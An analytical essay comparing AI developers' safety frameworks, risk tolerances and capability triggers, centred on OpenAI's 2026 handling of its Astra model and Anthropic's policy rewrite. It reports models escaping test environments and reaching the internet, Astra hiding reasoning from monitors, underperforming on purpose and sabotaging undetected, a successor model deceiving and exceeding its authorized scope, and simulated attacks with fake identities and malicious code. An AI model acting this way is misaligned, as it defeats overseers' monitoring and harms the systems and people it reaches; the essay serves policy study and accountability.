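The answer is much weaker for a model that deceives its testers, because the estimate could be wrong by a factor of thousands with no sign of it in the evidence. A tolerance could still help if the company had to prove that the risk was below the limit, since it would then have to wait if it couldn't tell. But if the model were deceptive enough, the company might never be able to prove this, and the tolerance would amount to a ban. That may be the right policy, but a company would be reluctant to adopt it by accident.

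### False precision

Companies have defended vague thresholds as honest. In a passage METR quotes, Microsoft says qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while people are still learning how to assess the risks.

A risk tolerance is a decision, so it can't be falsely precise. A company can decide to accept at most a 0.1% yearly chance of some disaster without knowing anything about its current risk. Its estimate of that risk can be falsely precise, but the company can avoid this by giving a range. If the range is 0.004% to 0.4%, a cautious company would see that the top exceeds its limit and either add safeguards or gather evidence until the range narrows.

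*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, an essay that called for numeric tolerances when no company had one, argues that companies make a choice about risk whenever they set a capability threshold, whether they realize it or not. In the invented example, a company that releases the model with safeguards that stop 90% of added attacks has accepted 0.04 attacks a year, even if it never calculated that figure.

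A better objection is that staff under pressure will adjust the estimate to fit the limit. If they assume 50 attackers a year instead of 200, the estimate falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and no outsider could prove that 50 is wrong. For its tolerance to be meaningful, a company would have to publish assumptions like this one or let people with no stake in the release make them.

### Legal exposure

A published limit would help anyone suing the company after a disaster, because lawyers could show a jury that the company had decided in advance how many deaths it would accept. The limit would also make it easier to prove, under California's law, that the company had broken its own framework.

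Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability, and reply that this is the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide. Accountability gives the public a good reason to want a number but gives companies no reason to offer one. Legal exposure probably does more than the scientific difficulties to explain why companies have not published one. Those difficulties would lead to wide ranges and frequent revisions, but companies have not published even a rough limit.

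Legislators could change the incentives by extending SB 53's protection for good-faith statements to companies that set a limit and honestly misjudge whether they meet it. In the EU, a company could also disclose a tolerance to the AI Office alone, and the public cannot find out whether any has.

Competition adds to the problem. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. A legal limit that applied to every developer would not have this effect.

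### Whose risk is it to accept?

The people who would die in an AI-enabled epidemic have not agreed to any company's risk tolerance. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) calls the tolerance each developer sets for itself "somewhat arbitrary".

The risks that separate companies accept also add up. If each of twelve companies keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe from its models to 0.1%, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1.2% in a year and 11% over ten years. Someone might accept 0.1% and be appalled by 11%, but no company can control the total by limiting its own risk. Only governments could set a limit on the total and divide it among companies.

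This is a convincing argument that companies should not choose alone, but it does not justify choosing without telling anyone, which is what happens now. A company that doubts its standing to decide could seek outside advice or public input before setting its acceptable level of risk. Almost every company in the audit scored 0% for this. Google DeepMind scored 10%, for mentioning research and information from industry forums.

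### What an outsider cannot show

Suppose a developer releases the model in the invented example, and an employee leaks its internal estimate of 0.04 added attacks a year. The developer's policy requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A journalist or California's Attorney General could check whether the company ran the tests it promised and published the reports it owed. Neither could show that the release broke the policy on likelihood, because the company can answer that 0.04 is sufficiently small. If the policy had set a limit of 0.01, they could show a breach, because the leaked estimate is four times that limit.

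Illinois will require auditors, and they will face the same difficulty because they cannot check a limit on likelihood if the framework does not set one.

If the company published a limit of 0.01 but kept its estimate of the probability of harm secret, outsiders could suspect a breach but not demonstrate one. They would need to see the estimate, or trust an auditor who had seen it. Outsiders could check xAI's limit on lying because xAI published its scores as well.

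Stelling and colleagues also argue that companies should write the number down so that people can see when they weaken it. Because an earlier version of Google DeepMind's policy gave a doubling as an example, they noticed that the company had dropped it. If the company has since decided to accept a larger chance of catastrophe, people have no earlier figure to compare with.

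## What happened when an OpenAI model reached the highest threshold?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no limit on the probability of harm, but if a model under development reaches Critical, the highest capability level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards. This rule first mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI's tests suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused only part of the work on Astra and released the model 27 days after announcing the finding.

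Another event complicates the story. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Evidence or reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused the Astra work that failed new security controls | A few days of internal tests, plus expert assessments |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and promised to revise the framework | The July break-in and the early evidence about Astra |
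| August 28 | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release | Hacking tests, expert assessments, and tests of refusals and behavior |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | The same, plus a simulation of employees' coding tasks |
| September 20 to October 1 | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent had reached the internet from a training environment |
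| September 28 | Shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than its predecessor's on two alignment tests |
| November 18 | Described its safeguards at each stage from training to release | Lessons from the July break-in |

OpenAI published test results along the way, but apparently no estimate of how likely severe harm was at any of these points.

### The August pause

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In response, OpenAI paused only the activities that did not yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that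 it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs and tests were continuing, but many other tasks remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI's new monitoring system checked every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produced. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

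### Was the halt rule followed?

Fortune and Axios both described the framework's requirement at the Critical level in milder terms than "halt". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had committed to pausing development, while Axios described the requirement as slowing down until the right safeguards were in place.

OpenAI has a reasonable defense based on the rule's literal wording. The rule requires a halt only until the company has specified safeguards, and OpenAI published a list of controls on the same day as its finding about Astra. On that reading, the halt could have ended almost as soon as it began. The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", and OpenAI could argue that it met this requirement by stopping whatever fell short of the controls.

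But most people would take "halt further development" to mean that the work stops, and some of Astra's training continued. The two-week pause does not amount to such a halt. In its September account, OpenAI said the pause came after the July break-in and was meant to harden the training systems, so the company would probably have paused even if Astra had been less capable at hacking.

The timing also weakened the rule. On August 28, OpenAI restarted the most important of its paused runs, a large one for future versions of Astra. It did not confirm that Astra was Critical until September 1. If the rule takes effect only on confirmation, there was little left to stop. If it takes effect when OpenAI can't rule the level out, development should have stopped on August 7.

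OpenAI is best described as having reinterpreted the rule. It stopped each piece of work until that work met the new controls, rather than stopping the model's development until safeguards existed. This may be the better policy, since researchers need to run a dangerous model to study and correct its behavior, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. But the company made the change while applying the rule to its own flagship model, when it had the most to gain from a lenient reading.

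### What settled the rating and the release

The evidence that Astra reached the Critical threshold is strong. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On that version, Astra did far better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

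Experts then had Astra try to attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that took control of the host computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. These results come close to the framework's description of a Critical model, though someone still had to judge whether they showed that Astra could break into "many" hardened systems.

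Showing that the safeguards were good enough was harder. OpenAI had to guard against both people using Astra for attacks and Astra taking harmful actions nobody had asked for.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that used jailbreaks to get help with hacking | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard assigned task | 56% | 0% |

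The first row means Astra still complied with 8.5% of the requests. Filters and monitoring might catch some of these, but OpenAI gave no combined rate for all the layers. The zero in the second row would be weak evidence if OpenAI ran only a few tests. OpenAI ran these tests without its cyber safeguards, so the result reflects Astra's own tendencies more than the behavior of the protected product.

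Like xAI's test scores, these rates are not probabilities of severe harm. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but gave no figure for the remaining risk or for the amount it would have accepted.

OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. The company acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

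OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported mixed evidence about Astra's safety. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But it was also better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

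OpenAI pointed out that in most of these cases it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. That is a fair point about how Astra usually behaves, but it is less reassuring about the monitors, which are meant to catch the unusual cases when a model misbehaves.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, an agent in training used a fault in its environment's internet address lookup to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the alert counted as critical, that was far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August. The company paused training and evaluation of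 its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two layers of network blocking.

During that pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which covered staying within its authorized scope and reporting what it had done.

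A capability threshold could not have led to this decision, because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the highest cybersecurity level. GPT-6.1 Astra's behavioral tendencies counted against it, and the framework treats those as part of the case for a model's safeguards, not as a threshold. OpenAI therefore applied a stricter standard than its thresholds required, but it did not publish that standard, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell or whether the next one will have to meet it.

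### The framework revision that has not appeared

OpenAI said in August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. At the end of September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said a framework to codify this was in progress. OpenAI hoped these documents would become safety cases, but doubted that AI companies could soon match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

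OpenAI does not seem to have released a revised Preparedness Framework by early December. Its *Safety* page lists an updated Model Spec and several system reports between October 7 and November 9, but no new framework. Version 2, from April 2025, is still the published policy.

OpenAI has since changed its practice. Its November 18 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once employees use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own behavior.

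Unlike the 2025 framework, the November approach bases safeguards on where the model is and what it can reach as well as on its abilities, so a model can need strict isolation even if no test has put it at Critical.

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. A new control system can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That is a useful measure of a safeguard, but it excludes any delay before the instruction, and the delay in September came either then or during the stop itself. OpenAI now stops the work automatically if its monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet.

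On November 30, OpenAI also proposed common thresholds for all frontier developers, who would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. OpenAI did not set the first threshold or specify the evidence a developer would need to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

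Anthropic made a comparable decision in April 2026, four months before OpenAI's announcement. It limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. It gave them access so that they could secure their software.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. The version in force had no threshold for cyberattacks, so hacking ability alone could not trigger any of the policy's requirements. Anthropic's separate compliance document for California does cover cyberattacks, but state law does not set a level of risk at which a company must withhold a model.

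| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity threshold in the company's main safety policy | None | Critical, the highest level |
| Effect of the decision | Limited who could use the model | Delayed some training and the release |
| Access at launch | Selected organizations | General, with the most advanced hacking abilities limited to testers |

Anthropic, which had no written trigger for hacking, released Mythos Preview more restrictively than OpenAI released Astra. This suggests that the decisions depended at least as much on each company's judgment as on its policy, although one comparison can't show that triggers are useless, and the models and their safeguards were different. OpenAI's threshold did force the company to say publicly which level Astra had reached, and it gave outsiders a rule to compare with the company's conduct. Outsiders couldn't make that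 comparison for Mythos Preview because Anthropic had no rule about hacking.

### Outside assessments

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for shelving the model and for its earlier pauses. The decision had real drawbacks for OpenAI, since it came the day before its annual developer event and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected people to dismiss the announcement as marketing, but noted signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

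But he thought it was negligent to let any private company make such decisions. OpenAI's competitors might take advantage of the delay, and OpenAI itself had repeatedly failed to contain its models. When its agents got into Australian government medical data, the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks.

The most serious evidence against the September release came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Jackson reported that on September 28 the institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and argue against accurate security reviews, and it put malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which might explain some of this behavior. But Robert Kirk, who leads the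 institute's alignment testing, replied that Astra's reasoning was uncertain and that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. OpenAI's tests and the institute's may both be accurate, because they put the model in different situations. However, OpenAI's case for release rested partly on its own results, and the institute's results should have made the company less confident. Without a published estimate of the risk, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company became less confident.

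The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, shortly before the framework faced its hardest test. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Four outside organizations now assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, in a pilot that began in November, more than two months after Astra's release.

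## Why did developers turn from capability triggers to risk judgments?

OpenAI's decision to release Astra depended more on its judgment of its safeguards than on the capability threshold the model had crossed. The reasons OpenAI and Anthropic have given for changing their policies only partly overlap.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI gave four reasons for rewriting its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

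- Stronger models need safeguards that the whole company has to plan together.
- It was releasing models more often, so it needed quick tests, backed by occasional deeper studies.
- More companies were building frontier models, and it wanted to share its latest thinking with them.
- A year of research, along with other companies' frameworks, had given it firmer views on how to prioritize risks.

OpenAI kept its capability thresholds, and none of these is a complaint about them. But the need for stronger safeguards explains why release decisions now depend less on them. Until then, OpenAI had considered its models safe because they were not good enough at biology or hacking to cause severe harm, even without safeguards. If a model can't do something dangerous, a capability test is enough to decide on its release. Once it can, the test shows only that the model needs safeguards, and the decision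 depends on whether refusals, monitoring and access limits will work. OpenAI expected to reach that point soon.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic was more critical of its own thresholds when it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the company could show governments and other companies evidence of danger and persuade them to act. But it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one.

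Anthropic's main example is biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that better models are available by the time they finish.

The question is hard to settle directly. In the invented example, the model triples attackers' success rate, from 0.1% to 0.3%. A trial would need about 7,800 people with the model and 7,800 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Trials of easier tasks need fewer people, but researchers then have to guess how well the results apply to a real weapon.

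Anthropic gave two more reasons: the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company would find it very hard to meet the highest requirements alone. On the second point, it cited a RAND report that calls Level 5 security "currently not possible". This is weak support, because Anthropic's own recommendations for the most capable models call for roughly Level 4.

Anthropic makes a better argument in the policy itself. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

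### Karnofsky's case against the old policy

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Giving his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly because of design flaws in the old policy. He did not see the lack of regulation as a new development, although Anthropic lists it among its reasons.

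Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked when it set a difficult but achievable goal. Making Claude resist jailbreaks on weapons questions took work from many teams with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the policy. He thinks the results on security were mixed. The company concentrated on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and he worries that it neglected more routine security.

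Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the later weapons and research thresholds within two years. People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers by the time they did. Karnofsky saw no way to put this protection in place in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting deployment so much that the effect would be similar.

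Declaring that a model had crossed a capability threshold could have badly damaged Anthropic. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the weapons risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused in this "grey zone" would look alarmist, while its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and hire people.

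### Other explanations

Companies have an interest in presenting their decisions well, so their stated reasons may not be the whole story.

Commercial pressure may be one reason, as both companies have openly mentioned competition or business costs. According to a second-hand summary, AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition. Karnofsky wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". OpenAI wanted faster tests because it was releasing models faster.

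The claim that either company changed its policy to protect revenue is only an inference. Anthropic's new policy fits that explanation, because the company kept safeguards it could already afford and dropped promises that could have stopped its work. But a company that sincerely wanted achievable goals could have made the same choices.

Commercial pressure explains why a company would not want to promise a pause in advance, but it explains Anthropic's later conduct less well. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and stopped the general release of new advanced models in November, though its policy required neither.

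New laws probably do not explain the change. OpenAI published version 2 in April 2025, a month after the third draft of the EU Code and five months before California's SB 53 became law. The final Code requires capability tiers, and SB 53 requires capability thresholds, so a company that only wanted to comply had no reason to drop its triggers.

Anthropic rewrote its policy after California's law and the Code were final, but it handles legal requirements in separate documents. The law explains xAI's changes much better than Anthropic's, since xAI adopted California's definition in December 2025 and much of the Code's wording in June 2026.

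SB 53's fines may still have discouraged precise promises, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives this as a reason. The companies also influenced the laws. Anthropic says the principles behind its policy helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code, and Williams and Freund describe companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three.

Developers also borrowed from one another. OpenAI credits Meta's framework for its criteria and notes that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's updated policy. Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight months.

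Borrowing between developers explains the similar vocabulary and procedures, but not why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Meta softened "Stop" and "Do not release" two months after Anthropic's change. It may have been following Anthropic, or OpenAI's 2025 framework, which already allowed release with adequate safeguards, but the dates aren't enough to tell which, if either.

Finally, companies may have wanted more discretion. After reviewing its lapses under the first policy, Anthropic said in October 2024, sixteen months before version 3.0, that it needed more flexibility. Karnofsky now favors fewer commitments where a company doesn't understand what they might require.

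OpenAI has not said that it wanted more discretion, but its framework gives its leaders a lot of it. They make the final decisions, appoint the Safety Advisory Group and can act without it, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". Leaders could want this freedom to respond better to new dangers or to avoid expensive safeguards, and the documents don't show which.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

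Both companies wrote clauses about what to do if a competitor is less careful. The idea dates from 2023, when METR suggested that policies include an exception for this case.

| | METR's suggestion, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Other developers' scaling poses unacceptable risks, and the company has exhausted other ways to prevent them | OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic's case for going ahead relies partly on rivals' models |
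| What the company may do | Continue scaling in some scenarios | Adjust the safeguards it requires in that area | Continue developing and releasing models |
| Limit on added risk | None stated | No meaningful increase in overall risk | None stated, but Anthropic must explain why the benefits justify the risk |
| Comparison with the rival | None stated | OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective | Anthropic must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare |
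| Disclosure | Tell employees, the board and state authorities that its scaling is no longer safe | Publicly acknowledge the change and share evidence that its safeguards are still better | Report the comparison and its efforts to raise awareness and encourage regulation |
| Approval | None stated | OpenAI's leadership, which the board can overrule | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the comparison plays a major role |

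OpenAI's clause is the strictest about safety because it is the only one that limits the added risk. Anthropic requires a fuller explanation and approval from more people.

The two companies also treat uncertainty about rivals differently. OpenAI can lower its safeguards under this clause only if it confirms that a rival has weaker ones, while Anthropic's policy allows the company to proceed when it doesn't know whether a rival's safeguards are weaker.

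A clause like this makes sense only if the company considers marginal risk, the risk its own choice adds to what already exists. In the invented example, a model without safeguards adds 400 expected deaths a year. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only half of the added attacks. A second company considers weakening its safeguards from stopping 90% of those attacks to stopping 70%. Four-fifths of attackers would use the rival's model either way, and the rest would use only the second company's.

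| Added deaths a year | Second company stops 90% | Second company stops 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Through the rival's model | 160 | 160 |
| Through the second company's model | 8 | 24 |
| Total | 168 | 184 |

The marginal risk of weakening the safeguards is 16 deaths a year. If the second company's model were the only one available, the same change would add 80, raising deaths from 40 to 120.

If each model were assessed as though it were the only one, against a fixed limit of 50 deaths a year, 90% safeguards would pass and 70% safeguards would fail, whatever the rival did. A capability threshold would not change in response to the rival either. A rival's release gives the company a reason to relax its safeguards only if the company considers how much difference its own model makes to the total number of deaths.

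That difference is hard to estimate. The change adds no deaths if every attacker would use the rival's model, and 80 if none would. OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase, so 16 added deaths might or might not count as one.

OpenAI also takes rivals into account less conspicuously, since its Safety Advisory Group considers their models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause's conditions do not apply to that step, so OpenAI could allow for a less careful rival without announcing it.

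### Could a fixed trigger bind a company?

Karnofsky says some people want commitments that leave as little room as possible for motivated reasoning, because they expect companies to do the wrong thing when the time comes. He calls this view "fair as far as it goes". He also admits that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, although the company could always revise its policy.

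He replies that a promise nobody will keep does harm. He does not believe any frontier company will pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. A company with little interest in safety would abandon the promise once it became expensive, which would discredit other safety commitments. If a company did care about safety, the promise would distort its planning and risk assessments in the meantime. He also thinks regulators should know that companies won't keep risks low without regulation.

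The pressure Karnofsky felt to conclude that models were below the trigger suggests that people at Anthropic took the rule seriously, which weakens part of his argument. If everyone had expected the company to ignore the trigger, there would have been little such pressure. The problem was that the company deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold would also face the consequences if it had.

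One option is to let outsiders judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under version 3.0, outside reviewers can criticize Anthropic's reasoning in public, but they do not make the decision. Karnofsky wanted regular external review soon, but said that the company had little experience with it and that independence is hard to ensure. Many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could be major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

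Another solution is to apply the same triggers to every developer, which OpenAI came to favor in late 2026. In September, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that Altman wanted companies to put competition aside on safety. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by AI labs, combined with government measures to change their incentives. When OpenAI proposed its common thresholds on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (*People must remain in control of the future*).

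OpenAI has thus returned to an if-then rule, on the condition that its rivals follow it too. Karnofsky's objection to unilateral pauses would still apply if the agreement were voluntary and some companies stayed out, because he believes some developers not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

### What evidence would favor each side?

The best evidence for critics of the change would be a case where a company stopped valuable work only because its written trigger required it to. The Astra case falls short of this because OpenAI would probably have paused some work anyway.

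Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are better evidence that triggers work, since Karnofsky credits the policy with making the company build them. They show that a trigger can make a company add protection it is able to add, which is easier than making it stop.

Defenders of open judgment can point out that written plans also go unfulfilled. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but the 2025 version was still in force when Astra reached that level in September 2026. OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise, but critics hope plans of this kind will bind companies.

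The best evidence for the defenders would be a company that publicly reported a high risk and then held back a model when no rule required it to. Anthropic's November halt to general releases comes close, although the company can resume whenever it likes. In April, the company had clarified that it could pause whenever it thought it appropriate, even if the policy did not require a pause.

Karnofsky also expected risk assessments to become more honest once unfavorable results had less severe consequences. Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, which could reflect either greater honesty or more dangerous models.

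Anthropic's handling of the automated research threshold is a less favorable, though uncertain, sign. METR thought it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic did not say they had, even though crossing it now has much lighter consequences than under the old policy. A clearer test would come if a Risk Report rated a catastrophic risk as high. Releasing the model without stronger safeguards would then be the best evidence yet for the critics, while holding it back would be the best yet for the defenders.
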